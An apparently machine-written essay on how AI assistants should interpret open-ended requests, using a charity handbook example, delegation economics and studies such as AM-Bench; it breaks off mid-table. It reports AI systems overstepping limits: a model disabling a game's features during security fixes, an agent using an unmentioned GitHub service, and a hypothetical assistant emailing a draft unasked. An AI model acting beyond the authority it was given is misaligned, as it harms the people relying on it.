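# Leaving a request open on purpose: deliberate underspecification as delegation to an AI assistant

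## What it means to leave part of a request open

A request to an AI assistant is underspecified when it leaves open something that affects the result, as most requests do. The underspecification is deliberate when the person wants the assistant to decide the point or would accept any choice. Often, though, a gap that looks the same in the text of the request is accidental, because the person had a preference but forgot to state it or thought it too obvious to mention.

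Suppose the coordinator of a small charity sends this message to an assistant with access to the charity's files and email: "Tidy up the volunteer handbook before Thursday's meeting." The coordinator has named a document, a kind of work and a deadline, but has left open, among other things, the order of the sections, their tone and the length of the handbook. The coordinator also hasn't said whether the assistant may change the handbook's expenses policy, whether it may delete the old versions in the shared folder, or whether it should send out the finished handbook.

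### The ladder of specification

In *Position*, a paper comparing natural language with programming languages and other formal notations, Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026) sort requests by how much the speaker wants beyond what they say, on a scale called the ladder of specification. Overspecification, at one end, gives the listener more information than they strictly need, as in "a cat, not a dog". This redundancy protects the message against error. Full specification comes next, with every relevant detail made explicit, as in program code or an exact numerical value for a colour.

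The next rung, pragmatic underspecification, covers most everyday requests. The speaker leaves some wishes unstated and expects the listener to infer them from context. Wagner and his co-authors include several situations here. A speaker with a clear intention has a particular outcome in mind and relies on shared knowledge to convey it. For example, someone who asks for "professional styling" assumes that the listener knows the usual standards of design. A speaker with an unformed preference has no conscious view at first and discovers one only on seeing a result. A speaker who delegates cares about the outcome of a choice but trusts the listener's judgment to make it, like a manager who tells an engineer to "handle the deployment". The last rung is indifference, where the speaker accepts any of the options left open.

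The handbook request touches most of these rungs at once. Suppose the coordinator's state of mind is as follows.

| Left unsaid | What the coordinator has in mind | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the sections | Whatever helps a new volunteer find things; the assistant can judge | Delegation |
| Tone | No view yet, though a chatty draft will turn out to grate | Unformed preference |
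| Length | Ten pages or fourteen, it makes no difference | Indifference |
| Expenses policy | The trustees set the rates, so the rates stay as they are | Clear intention |
| Old versions | Keep them, because the treasurer still consults last year's | Clear intention |
| Sending it out | Nobody gets it until the coordinator has read it | Clear intention |

Only the deadline in the message is close to fully specified, and writing "before Thursday's meeting, so not after it" would overspecify it. A different coordinator could send the same eight words and fill the middle column quite differently. One who was tired of the old expenses policy might hope the assistant would fix it. Because the ladder classifies what people want, an assistant can't place a gap on it from the sentence alone and has to look for signs elsewhere.

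Only delegation and indifference are deliberate underspecification. In both, the person intends the assistant to settle something, and the assistant's latitude is the range of choices the person intends it to make for itself. The coordinator's silence about the expenses policy is an accidental omission, because the coordinator has already settled the matter but failed to mention it. The silence about tone is neither deliberate underspecification nor an accidental omission, because the coordinator has not yet formed a preference about tone or decided to leave it to the assistant.

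The last two rows of the table, deleting files and sending email, also differ from the rest because they are actions in the world and require authority, meaning permission to act on the person's behalf. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of how AI agents cope with incomplete tasks, separates this kind of information from a task's goal and the context needed to carry it out. Its third category, constraints, covers permitted actions, approval rules and requirements to preserve things. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) instead defines delegation broadly enough to include a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. The narrower sense of delegation is safer for reading requests. A coordinator who trusts an assistant to decide the order of the handbook's sections has not told it to email them to forty volunteers. Emailing them anyway would be overreach, an action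 outside the authority the person gave, even if every volunteer were pleased to have the handbook early.

### Why delegation is not indifference

When a user delegates a choice, the assistant can still choose wrongly. This distinguishes delegation from indifference, which is easy to confuse with it because the assistant makes the choice in both cases. Alphabetical order would satisfy every word of the handbook request, but the coordinator would have good reason to complain about finding "Accidents" at the front and "Welcome" at the back. Someone who was indifferent between ten pages and fourteen would have no reason to complain about receiving eleven.

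Indifference has limits too. Wagner and colleagues give the example "use any reasonable color scheme", in which the word "reasonable" already excludes some schemes. Similarly, a ninety-page handbook would be a failure even for a coordinator who does not care about length within the ordinary range. Within these limits, an indifferent person has nothing at stake, while a person who delegates still wants a good choice and has left it to someone else to find.

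Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser's "Picking and Choosing" distinguishes choosing, which is selecting an option because one prefers it, from picking, which is selecting when preferences are level and no reason favours one option over another. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein remarks in *Picking vs. Choosing* that picking is easier and simpler. An assistant can pick when the person is indifferent, but when the person has delegated the decision, it has to choose for reasons they would recognise as serving them. Wagner and his co-authors draw a similar distinction between strong autonomy, which gives the listener full discretion, and weak autonomy, which obliges the listener to act in the speaker's interest.

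Delegation therefore shifts work to someone else. In *Second-Order Decisions*, a study of the strategies people use to avoid deciding things case by case, Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1998) list delegation among the strategies that take little effort in advance but can heavily burden whoever makes the eventual decision. Here, the coordinator writes eight words and leaves the assistant to work out what a new volunteer needs to find first.

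### Acceptable outputs and task specificity

The same paper that sets out the ladder defines these ideas formally. The space of possible outputs is, for the coordinator, every handbook the assistant could produce. A constraint is a yes-or-no test on an output. Explicit constraints are tests that the person states in the request, such as the deadline. Implicit constraints are tests that the person intends and expects the listener to apply without being told, such as leaving the expenses rates alone. An output that fails one of these is as much a failure as one that misses the deadline. The set of acceptable outputs contains every output that passes all the explicit and implicit tests. Where the person is indifferent, there is no test, so acceptable outputs can differ in that respect.

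Task specificity measures how narrow the set is. In full, it is the least information that the finished output must carry about the output the person envisaged, if it is to be acceptable with a probability above some chosen level. When all outputs are equally likely, this reduces to a difference between two logarithms:

specificity = log₂(number of possible outputs) − log₂(number of acceptable outputs)

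Say the assistant could produce 1,024 equally likely handbooks and 64 of them would satisfy the coordinator. The specificity is 10 − 6 = 4 bits, one for each halving needed to get from 1,024 to 64. If the coordinator then adds a requirement that half of the 64 fail, 32 remain and the specificity rises to 10 − 5 = 5 bits. A requirement that all 64 already meet adds no bits and is therefore overspecification. Specificity ranges from zero, when any handbook would do, to 10 bits, when only one of the 1,024 would. Wagner and his co-authors use the measure to argue that very precise tasks need formal languages.

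Suppose the wording of the original request alone narrows the 1,024 handbooks to 256. The coordinator has then stated 2 of the 4 bits, and the assistant has to infer the other 2 from context. If it ignored context and picked one of the 256 at random, it would satisfy the coordinator one time in four.

A yes-or-no test works better for the expenses rates than for the order of the sections, since one acceptable order may be better than another. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) uses a graded measure to study assistants that ask questions before generating an image. Each detail the user wants has a weight between 0 and 1, and the value of a result is the weighted share of those details that it contains. If unchanged expenses rates have a weight of 1, a sensible order 0.6 and the right tone 0.4, a handbook that gets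 only the tone wrong scores 1.6 out of 2, or 0.8, while one that gets only the rates wrong scores 0.5. The weights show why a short request can be a good one. According to the paper, a good prompt states what is essential and leaves the rest implicit, and people can go wrong in what they leave out as well as in how little they say.

People are poor judges of what a listener needs to be told. Abbaschian (2026) reviews research on misunderstanding from nine fields in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* and points to the illusion of transparency, in which speakers overestimate how obvious their intentions are and so supply less than the listener needs. A coordinator who knows that the trustees set the expenses rates may never notice that the assistant lacks this information.

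The formal picture also fits poorly when a user's preferences are unformed, because it assumes that the set of acceptable outputs exists before the work begins. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson, finds the draft too formal, and requests "a unique tone", but cannot say what kind when asked. An emotional draft is too much, a toned-down one is too distant, and the user realises only after several more turns that the essay should be personally revealing but emotionally restrained. In the paper's model, drafts and suggestions bring new requirements to mind, so the set of acceptable outputs shrinks during the work. The model treats these preferences as existing dispositions that a draft reveals. *DiscoverLLM* concedes that people may instead build a preference out of whatever the assistant shows them, which would give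 the assistant more influence over what they end up wanting.

Records of real use show that people readily add information to a request later. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an AI agent that searches the literature and writes cited reports. They compared the first and final versions of queries that the researchers had reworded after reading an answer. In 176 of 203 pairs, the final version contained information missing from the first. Of those 176 first versions, 45% lacked limits of scope such as a period or a population, 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer. Some lacked more than one of these. The sample is small and contains only reworded queries, so it gives no rate for requests in general. Comparing two versions also doesn't show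 whether the researcher had forgotten the detail, thought it obvious, or discovered it by reading the first answer.

### Underspecification and ambiguity

Philosophers of language use "ambiguous" more strictly than most people, who apply it to almost any unclear request. For philosophers, an expression is ambiguous when it has more than one meaning, and underspecified when its meaning is clear but leaves a detail open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of a man with three sisters who says he will visit one of them. Everyone understands the sentence without knowing which city he is going to. Similarly, the coordinator's request to "tidy up the handbook" has a clear enough meaning but leaves the order of the sections open. A request to "cut the expenses section" would have been ambiguous, because "cut" can mean shorten or remove.

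The same entry gives an example of how context fills such a gap. "I ordered filet mignon" does not specify whether the meat should arrive cooked or raw. A diner who gets it raw in a restaurant will protest that this was not what the order meant, while a customer at a butcher's shop will not. The words are the same, but the restaurant setting adds an implicit constraint that the meat be cooked.

Research on AI assistants has no settled definition of underspecification. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say that an ambiguous request leaves doubt about which problem the user means to pose, whereas an underspecified one poses its problem clearly but omits facts needed to solve it. They add that ambiguity is usually visible in the request, because the competing readings are there, while underspecification leaves no such trace. On their definition, the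 missing information concerns the case, not the user's intent, so the coordinator's unspoken wishes would not fit it well. In AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues instead make underspecification the general term and divide it into ambiguity, as in a request for "a suitable summary" of a file, and missingness, as in a request that names the file but no deliverable. Abbaschian reserves "intent underspecification" for a speaker who has not yet formed a settled meaning, which is close to an unformed preference. Results from these works can therefore be compared only after checking what each one removed from its requests. Only the broad sense, any gap that affects the result, covers all six of the coordinator's gaps.

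### What silence should stand for

An assistant that notices an open point can ask the person a clarifying question before settling it. It can also make the choice itself and either report it so that the person can correct it, which is a stated assumption, or say nothing. The person can try to leave fewer gaps by writing more instructions, but this risks over-constraint, the point past which further instructions make the result worse. The assistant still needs a default for handling open points, because it cannot ask about everything and often cannot tell whether a gap is deliberate.

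Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit explain how a default of this sort lets someone act without all the relevant facts. A rule with exceptions, such as "update the expenses policy unless the trustees have fixed it", leaves an assistant stuck if it has no information about what the trustees have done. It could carry on under a presumption, such as "treat the policy as fixed until someone says otherwise". Contract law also uses defaults where an agreement leaves something out. Some supply what most parties would have wanted, while others press the party better placed to clarify the terms to do so, by ruling against that party if it does not. With an assistant, it is not obvious which party is better placed, because the coordinator knows what they want but the assistant is the one that found the gap.

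*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes that an assistant act freely inside an authorised boundary, ask at its edge, and escalate or abstain beyond it. If the person hasn't set a boundary, someone still has to decide where it lies. The coordinator's silence could mean that the assistant may use its judgment, that the missing details must be settled before work starts, or that the assistant may edit the handbook but not delete or send anything. The main views differ on what an assistant should assume when a request leaves something unspecified.

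## The case for reading an open request as delegation

On one view, whatever a person leaves open is the assistant's to decide. An assistant given the handbook request should choose the order, tone and length that it thinks would serve the coordinator, and get on with the work. It should ask only when it has a particular reason to think the coordinator wants to choose. Someone can hold this view about the handbook's contents and still deny that silence ever permits an assistant to delete files or send email.

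### What a complete request would take

Specifying every detail of a request takes effort, and it is hard to know when to stop. The coordinator could specify the order of the sections, then the style of the headings, then what to do with two overlapping paragraphs, and soon it would be quicker to edit the handbook without help. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, asked professionals to write project briefs for a colleague and for an AI. One software engineer said that a good colleague works out the "unspoken and probably unexplored" requirements behind a brief. If nobody has explored a requirement yet, writing the brief more carefully would not have included it.

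Some gaps come to light only during the work. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to find out whether a piece of software called smolmachines could safely run untrusted code. The model was working in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a remote machine that turned out to lack the hardware support smolmachines needs. It noted the failure and moved to a "Plan B", which was to run the tests on servers belonging to the code-hosting service GitHub, through a temporary workflow that it would remove at the end. Willison called this a creative solution. He could not have given an instruction about the obstacle, because he did not know it was there. (The remedy also used a service that he had not mentioned, which raises a question of authority as well as one of method.)

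The assistant may also know more than the person about how to do the job. The coordinator knows the volunteers, but the assistant can read every old version of the handbook in a minute and may have a better idea of how to lay one out. In that case, detailed instructions would replace the assistant's better-informed judgment with the coordinator's.

### A worked example from the economics of delegation

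Economists call the person who wants a decision made the principal and the one who makes it the agent. The agent knows more about the circumstances but has its own preferences. Bengt Holmström, in *On The Theory of Delegation* (1984), analyses a principal who chooses a set of permitted decisions and lets the agent pick from it. Alonso and Matouschek, in *Optimal delegation* (2008), study the same problem for a principal who cannot commit to payments that depend on what happens. This assumption suits AI assistants fairly well, since the coordinator can't offer an assistant a bonus for a good handbook and can only adjust how much it may decide.

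Suppose the handbook needs a section on home visits. The right length depends on what has gone wrong on past visits, which the assistant can learn from the charity's incident log. The coordinator hasn't had time to read the log and knows only that the right length is between zero and one page, with every length in that range equally likely. The loss from a wrong length is the square of the error, so missing by 0.2 of a page is four times as bad as missing by 0.1.

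The best fixed instruction the coordinator can give is "half a page". Its expected loss is the average squared distance between 0.5 and a number drawn evenly from 0 to 1:

loss from a fixed instruction = 1/12 ≈ 0.083

If the assistant instead reads the log and works out the right length, but always writes 0.1 of a page too much, the loss is 0.1² = 0.01, about an eighth of the loss from the fixed instruction. In general, the loss from a delegate with bias b is b², so delegation does better than the coordinator's guess as long as b² is below 1/12, which allows the assistant to overrun by up to about 0.289 of a page every time.

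The coordinator can do slightly better still by capping the length. Holmström proved that in this setting the best set of permitted decisions is an interval, and here the best interval has an upper end of 1 − b, or 0.9 of a page. The cap matters only when the right length is above 0.8, where the assistant would otherwise write more than 0.9, and it brings those sections closer to the right length. The expected loss falls to b² − (4/3)b³, or roughly 0.0087. With the best cap for its bias, a delegate beats the fixed instruction at any bias below 0.5. Alonso and Matouschek show that an interval is also best in a wider range of cases, as long as the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's.

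*Delegation and discretion* shows that the greater the risk of an untrustworthy agent, the less discretion the principal should offer. Narrowing the interval of permitted choices also takes some good options away from trustworthy agents.

The coordinator could instead ask the assistant what the log shows and then set the length personally. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) compared delegation with this kind of consultation and showed that the principal does better to delegate unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the principal's uncertainty. An agent that wants a longer section has a reason to exaggerate, and a principal who knows this has to discount the agent's report.

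Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model of self-interested advice can be used to calculate the damage. With a bias of 0.1, the assistant can credibly convey only whether the right length is below or above 0.3 of a page. The coordinator then sets the length at 0.15 in the first case and 0.65 in the second, for an expected loss of about 0.031, three times the loss from delegating. (At exactly 0.3 the assistant would like 0.4, midway between the two lengths, so it gains nothing by misreporting.) Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

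This part of the theory applies less well to AI assistants because it depends on an agent that shades its reports to get its way. An assistant that summarised the log accurately would let the coordinator choose exactly the right length, with no loss except the time spent reading and deciding. Even when experts are self-interested, *Informational control and organizational design* shows that consultation beats delegation if the principal can restrict how precise the expert's information is. The coordinator's better reason for delegating is to avoid studying the incident log, which is why they handed over the handbook.

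### Initiative and overload

Delegation can also change how hard the agent works. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the paper's model, the principal and the agent each put effort into learning which of several projects is good, and either may fail. A principal with formal authority picks the project she likes best if she is well informed. If she has learned nothing, she keeps formal authority but the agent has real authority, because she does best to approve his proposal rather than risk a worse project by overruling him blindly.

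Some invented figures show the trade-off. Let the principal's favourite project be worth 1 to her and the agent's favourite worth 0.8. She has a 50% chance of becoming informed and he has a 60% chance. If she keeps formal authority, she gets her favourite half the time and otherwise relies on him:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.74

If she hands formal authority over, he chooses his favourite whenever he is informed, and takes her suggestion when he is ignorant and she is not:

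0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.68

So far she has only lost control. But an agent whom nobody can overrule has more reason to investigate. If his chance of becoming informed rises to 90%, her expected benefit is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.77, which is more than she would get by keeping control. These sums don't subtract anything for each party's effort.

It isn't clear that an AI assistant reads a folder less carefully when it expects the coordinator to overrule it, so the gain in initiative may not carry over. Aghion and Tirole's argument about overload applies more directly. A principal with formal authority over too many decisions has little time to inform herself about any of them, so she loses effective control and ends up endorsing many proposals that are not the best for her. Similarly, a coordinator who insists on approving every heading in the handbook, on a day with no time to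 think about headings, keeps the right to decide but gains little control over the result.

Aghion and Tirole add that a superior who deals with the same subordinate repeatedly can build a reputation for leaving minor matters alone and stepping in on important ones. An assistant that remembers earlier work could use such a history as some evidence of what the person's silence means.

### Facts about the work and facts about the person

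The worked example has so far assumed that the assistant knows what the coordinator would want once the facts are known, but real assistants make mistakes about this. The coordinator may like short sections, or may want home visits to get extra space because a trustee has complained. If the assistant's estimate of what the coordinator wants is off by a random amount that averages zero and is unrelated to the log's contents, the expected loss from delegation is the squared bias plus the variance of that error. With a variance of 0.05, the loss is 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06, and delegation still beats the fixed instruction. If the variance is 0.08, the loss is 0.09, and the coordinator would have done better to write "half a page".

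| Arrangement, with a bias of 0.1 wherever the assistant has a say | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Coordinator fixes the length at half a page | 0.083 |
| Assistant reports on the log, coordinator decides | 0.031 |
| Assistant decides | 0.010 |
| Assistant decides, up to 0.9 of a page | 0.009 |
| Assistant decides, with an error of variance 0.05 about what the coordinator wants | 0.060 |
| Assistant decides, with an error of variance 0.08 about what the coordinator wants | 0.090 |

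The break-even variance is about 0.073, or a typical miss of 0.27 of a page. The coordinator's own guess typically misses by 0.29. Delegation therefore fails here only if the assistant knows almost as little about what the coordinator wants as the coordinator knows about the incident log.

In general, the loss from a fixed instruction equals the person's uncertainty about the work, while the loss from delegation equals the assistant's squared bias plus its uncertainty about the person. Delegation therefore helps more when the missing facts are about the work, such as what went wrong on past visits, than when they are about the person's taste. A coordinator who writes "I like these sections short, but check the log" supplies the facts about taste and leaves the assistant to find the facts about the work. If the assistant understands the remark perfectly, only the loss of 0.01 from its bias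 remains. The calculation does not cover preferences the person has not yet formed.

Two cases that Willison describes show that an assistant's guesses about taste can turn out well or badly. In October 2026 he quoted Jacob Sansbury, whose company makes Spawn, an online game that players modify by typing requests. The company had tried OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on the fixes from a security review, and everything stopped working. The model had switched off the insecure features and marked them for restoration once the fixes were done. This made the game secure, but the model had misjudged what the company would accept. Nobody there would have thought to say that the game should keep running. In July Willison had asked Claude Fable 5 for a small command-line coding agent. The model also added a way for other Python programs to use it, which he had not requested and was "delighted to see".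 These cases don't show how often such guesses succeed.

### How organisations give open orders

Organisations that rely on delegation have worked out what the person giving the order still needs to supply. In *The Principles of Sociotechnical Design* (1976), an article on designing work that combines people and machines, the social scientist Albert Cherns set out a principle of minimum critical specification. The designer should find out what is essential and specify only that. Cherns thought that an organisation may need to be precise about what people must do, but seldom about how they do it. Specifying too much closes off options that the people doing the work could have used. He pointed to British railway workers, who had shown that they could halt the system by following every rule.

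Armies call a similar practice mission command. The US Army's manual *Mission Command* (2019) tells commanders to issue orders that state the result they want and leave the method to subordinates. The commander's intent gives the purpose of the operation and the situation that should exist at the end, so that if circumstances change, a subordinate can depart from the order's details and still serve its purpose. The order also sets limits, such as boundaries between units. The manual lists competence, mutual trust and shared understanding among the principles of mission command, and says commanders should keep tighter control over less experienced subordinates.

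Both practices support open requests, but more deliberate ones than the coordinator's eight words about the handbook, which give neither a purpose nor a limit. A request in the spirit of Cherns or the manual might read: "This is for new volunteers, who need to find the safety rules fast. Keep the expenses rates and the old versions as they are, and don't send it to anyone. The rest is up to you." This is still short and leaves the order and length open, but the coordinator has settled the points where a wrong guess would cause serious problems, and the last sentence makes the delegation explicit. An assistant that gets only the original eight words has to guess the purpose and the limits, without the training and common experience that an officer can draw on.

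### Letting a coding agent use its judgment

Some developers of AI assistants now recommend this way of working. In July, Willison (2026) passed on a tip from Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar, who work on Claude Code at Anthropic. They thought it better to tell the model to use its own judgment about when to write tests than to tell it to run automated tests for larger features and skip them for small changes to wording or design.

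Wu explained the reasoning in Willison (2026), *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. The team's standing instructions told the model to always check changes to the part of a program that users see. When the team reviewed its instructions, it found that several were wrong about 10% of the time. Someone who asks for a quick fix to one line of text may not want the model to launch the whole application to check it. The team rewrote the instruction to explain why such checks are useful and to ask for them on larger changes. Wu then doubted the new version too, because it doesn't define a large change, and small changes may also need checking. Each attempt at a rule left some cases to judgment, much as "half a page" is wrong for most of the lengths the incident log might need.

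Willison tried a related tip the same day. The programmer Jesse Vincent had suggested saving money by having Fable hand smaller jobs to cheaper models, so Willison told it to "use your judgement" about which model to use for each coding task. Claude saved a note for future sessions that recorded his words and added a reason he had not given, cost and efficiency. The note also set out a division of work he had not specified, with substantial coding assigned to one cheaper model, trivial edits to another, and design, auditing and the review of results kept for the main model. He reported that he was getting a lot done while using up his Fable allowance more slowly, though he had only just started.

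The testing tip came from people who build the product, and Willison's post doesn't compare results under the two instructions. The chat also shows how much the advice depends on the model. The team gives its newest models a much shorter set of standing instructions and keeps the full set for older ones. Whether shorter instructions produce better work is a separate question from who should decide. Willison remarked that models from a year earlier could not have judged whether a change needed testing. In the worked example's terms, some assistants make a smaller error about what the person wants, so the same open request may suit one assistant and not another.

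The tip also supports this view less than it seems to. A person who says "Use your judgement" is delegating explicitly. This shows that people sometimes want the assistant to decide, but not that they want this whenever they say nothing. Wu's remarks are more directly relevant to what people leave unsaid. She said that users dislike it when Claude Code finishes two parts of a five-part job and asks whether to continue, and that Anthropic trains the model to make good assumptions when people are not specific. She still advised people to be as specific as they can.

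### Compass and railway tracks

If people wanted AI assistants to treat open points as delegated, one might expect them to brief an assistant as they would a trusted colleague. Petridis and colleagues tested this with 16 software engineers, researchers and designers from their own institution, all experienced with AI tools that work alone for long stretches. Each participant imagined managing a team that was about to get a new member, and chose a complex project that would take a few months. The projects ranged from a gesture-controlled musical instrument to a major home renovation. Participants spent 20 minutes writing a brief for a human colleague and 20 minutes writing one for an AI, in varying order, then explained the differences in an interview. The researchers described the AI as competent, able to search the internet, run code and write documents, and powered by the leading models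 of the time, which they listed as Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.

The briefs for AI averaged 346 words and those for people 175. Both covered motivation, goals, milestones and open questions, but Petridis and colleagues compare the briefs for people to a compass, because they gave a direction and left the route open. Participants suggested possible lines of research, explained why the project mattered, and asked questions such as "would you be interested in...". The briefs for AI were more like railway tracks. All 16 participants prescribed the outputs in detail. One asked for a score from 0 to 100 for the novelty of his research, and another scripted a sample dialogue for a writing tool. Eight listed sources for the AI to use. Many also specified when it had to stop and report, for example to give a daily update or to get search terms approved before starting a literature review.

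The interviews suggest that much of the reason participants left requests open for a colleague but not for an AI was distrust, so this difference is weaker evidence against reading open requests to an AI as delegation than it first appears. Participants expected an AI to follow the letter of an instruction and miss its spirit, to commit fully to one direction, or to take the easiest route and declare the job done too early. One feared that an AI told to "use a database" would install something powerful but very hard to maintain, where a colleague would see that the project needed something simple. In the terms of the worked example, participants thought the assistant's error about what they wanted was large. Someone who believes that has good reason to write fixed instructions, even if they would much rather delegate.

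Distrust doesn't account for all of the extra length, though. Participants also gave the AI background that a colleague would already have. One said he would hire a professional for the renovation because such a person knows which offices to consult. Others wrote more because an AI, unlike a colleague, would be neither overwhelmed nor insulted by 5,000 files. These reasons would still apply to an assistant that everyone trusted completely. The added background also doesn't necessarily narrow the assistant's latitude. A coordinator who attaches the incident log makes the request longer but leaves the length of the home-visits section as open as before. The word counts therefore overstate how much control the participants wanted.

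One detail in the briefs fits the delegation view less well. A participant who demanded daily reports from the AI added that it should otherwise "feel free to explore as broadly and widely as you see fit". Petridis and colleagues found no such permissions in the briefs for people. Participants assumed that a colleague already had creative latitude, but felt they had to grant it to an AI. An assistant that treats silence as delegation is therefore relying on a convention that these participants applied only to colleagues. It is less clear whether the same holds for short everyday requests, since someone who writes eight words about a handbook has plainly not tried to dictate each step.

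Nobody, human or AI, carried out any of the briefs, so the study can show what experienced users expected of an AI but not whether they were right. A compass brief might have produced equally good work from the same models, and a long brief might have failed in ways its writer had not foreseen. The study didn't test participants' faith in their imaginary colleagues either. Participants may also have sharpened the contrast because they wrote both versions in one sitting, for researchers who were going to ask about the differences. To find out whether the distrust was justified, someone would have to give both briefs to the same assistant and have the writers judge the results without knowing which brief had produced them. The answer could well differ for today's models, which are much more capable than the ones the participants had in mind. Petridis and colleagues expect that users may move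 from railway tracks towards a compass as drafts, trial runs and check-ins build trust.

The participants' ideal assistant was more independent than the AI they wrote for. They wanted it to infer what they meant, set priorities and challenge flawed assumptions, and they were glad not to have to motivate or thank it. But they also wanted it to talk with them before it began, partly because they often had no clear picture of the result themselves. The participant who worried about the database wished the AI would stop and ask, "what is it you really want?" An assistant that took every gap as permission to proceed would show the initiative they wanted but skip that conversation.

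## The case for closing gaps before work starts

Other people would rather settle open points before the assistant has done much work. Some want the person to write a fuller request, and they think the coordinator should have sent more than eight words. Others accept a short request as long as the assistant asks about whatever is missing. Both groups think a wrong guess usually causes more trouble than writing the few words that would have prevented it.

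### What fills a gap

When a request leaves something unspecified, an assistant tends to do whatever is usual. In Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), Thariq Shihipar warns that Claude often responds to a vague request with industry best practices that may not suit the task. It might open a volunteer handbook with a mission statement and give two pages to the grievance procedure, when the charity's volunteers may be forty neighbours who mostly want to know whom to ring when nobody answers the door. Since many people leave out the same things, their results also tend to look alike.

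Voloshin's Newsweek opinion piece, *Stop treating AI agents like mind readers* (2026), describes a request for a four-function calculator that produces an app with a login page, a leaderboard and a demand for camera access. He advises businesses to treat an assistant like an intern, with a defined output, narrow permissions and only the information needed for the task. Voloshin sells AI-integration services, and he gives no figures for how often this happens. The calculator's extras also resemble the unrequested Python feature that delighted Willison, so the same habit of adding features can please one person and waste another's time.

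A more capable assistant would still have this problem. Suppose a brilliant friend offers to clear the coordinator's inbox. The friend writes well and works fast, but doesn't know that "Pat" is the landlord, that the council's surveys can wait for months, or that one volunteer takes offence at short replies. The friend would need pages of instructions to answer everything as the coordinator would. Delegation is weakest when it depends on facts like these about the person delegating. The friend, or an assistant with access to the sent folder, could learn some of them there. But neither would find out from it that the coordinator decided yesterday to stop lending out the minibus.

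### When describing costs more than making

Adding detail to a request helps only up to a point, because some results are harder to describe than to make. Wagner and colleagues prove a version of this in their specificity crossover theorem. It compares the length, in bits, of an ordinary-language description that a model turns into the result with the length of what the person would write to produce the result directly in a formal language. They count the format of the finished output as the formal language, so a programmer would write the code, a composer would write the score, and the coordinator would edit the handbook.

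The proof starts with the ordinary-language route, in which information passes from the output the person has in mind to a task, then to a description, and then to the model's output. Each step can lose information about what the person has in mind, but none can add any. If the task has a specificity of σ bits, the description must therefore carry at least σ bits.

The next step adds the cost of using a general-purpose language. Ordinary language has to serve every subject, so it doesn't match the patterns of any one subject exactly. Bananas in pictures are usually yellow, for example, but people seldom write "yellow banana", because the colour goes without saying. Wagner and colleagues call the resulting overhead the translation gap. Formally, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of outputs in the domain and the distribution that ordinary language implies, which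 measures the extra bits needed when a code suits the wrong distribution. This gives a lower bound:

length in ordinary language ≥ specificity + translation gap

A formal language avoids the translation gap but has to spell out one complete output, even if the person would have accepted many others. Its length is the entropy of the outputs, which is the least number of bits that can identify one of them on average, plus whatever redundancy the formal language has:

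length in formal language = entropy + redundancy

Setting the two lengths equal gives the crossover:

crossover specificity = entropy + redundancy − translation gap

In the earlier example of 1,024 equally likely handbooks, the entropy is 10 bits. If the redundancy is 1 bit and the translation gap is 4 bits, the formal route takes 11 bits and the crossover is at a specificity of 7 bits. At the earlier specificity of 4 bits, an ordinary-language description needs at least 8 bits, so it can be shorter than the formal route. If only four handbooks are acceptable, the specificity is 8 bits and the description needs at least 12, so the formal route is shorter. Below the crossover, ordinary language is not guaranteed to be shorter, because the theorem gives only its minimum length, which a wordy writer will exceed.

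Wagner and colleagues consider colour images of 250 by 250 pixels, of which there are 2 to the power of 1,500,000. With an alphabet of 32 characters, each character carries 5 bits, so picking out any one image would take 300,000 characters, about the length of a novel. People want only a tiny fraction of these images, but Wagner and colleagues cite records from the image generator Midjourney in which people's prompts became longer and more complex over repeated attempts.

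The theorem assumes a single attempt and measures effort only by length. Wagner and colleagues note that failed attempts add to the effort of using ordinary language, which lowers the crossover point, while the effort of learning a formal language raises it. The formal language's redundancy must also be smaller than the translation gap. Otherwise, ordinary language could take less effort even for the most exact tasks.

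The proof assumes that the request is the only source of information about what the person has in mind. An assistant that can read the charity's old handbooks has another source, so the coordinator can write less than the theorem requires. The proof also adds the whole translation gap to every description, however vague, so a request that any handbook would satisfy still takes 4 bits, when it should need hardly any words. If vague requests incur only part of the gap, the true crossover is above 7 bits. The general claim still holds, because a description of one exact handbook would still take 14 bits, compared with 11.

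So the theorem supports fuller requests only up to a point. When the coordinator needs something exact, such as the trustees' table of expenses rates, it is better to paste the table in than to describe it. Wagner and colleagues recommend this kind of mixture, with formal language for the exact parts of a job and ordinary language for the rest. Shihipar similarly suggests that programmers point Claude to existing code that behaves the right way, even if it is in a different programming language.

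### What each kind of gap costs

AM-Bench, published in October 2026, provides some evidence about what a person with only a few minutes to spend on a request should put in first. Huang and colleagues adapted 48 computer tasks, such as transcribing audio and setting the permissions on a shared folder, and wrote seven versions of each. One gave all the information, and the other six left the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. For example, one version of a task about a sales report left out which data source was authoritative.

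The experiment tested five models in four harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and manages its input. With three runs of every combination, there were 20,160 runs, each lasting up to five minutes. Nobody answered any questions the agents asked. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task and broke none of the task's constraints, including any left out of the version it was given.

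| Version of the task | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Tokens used (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
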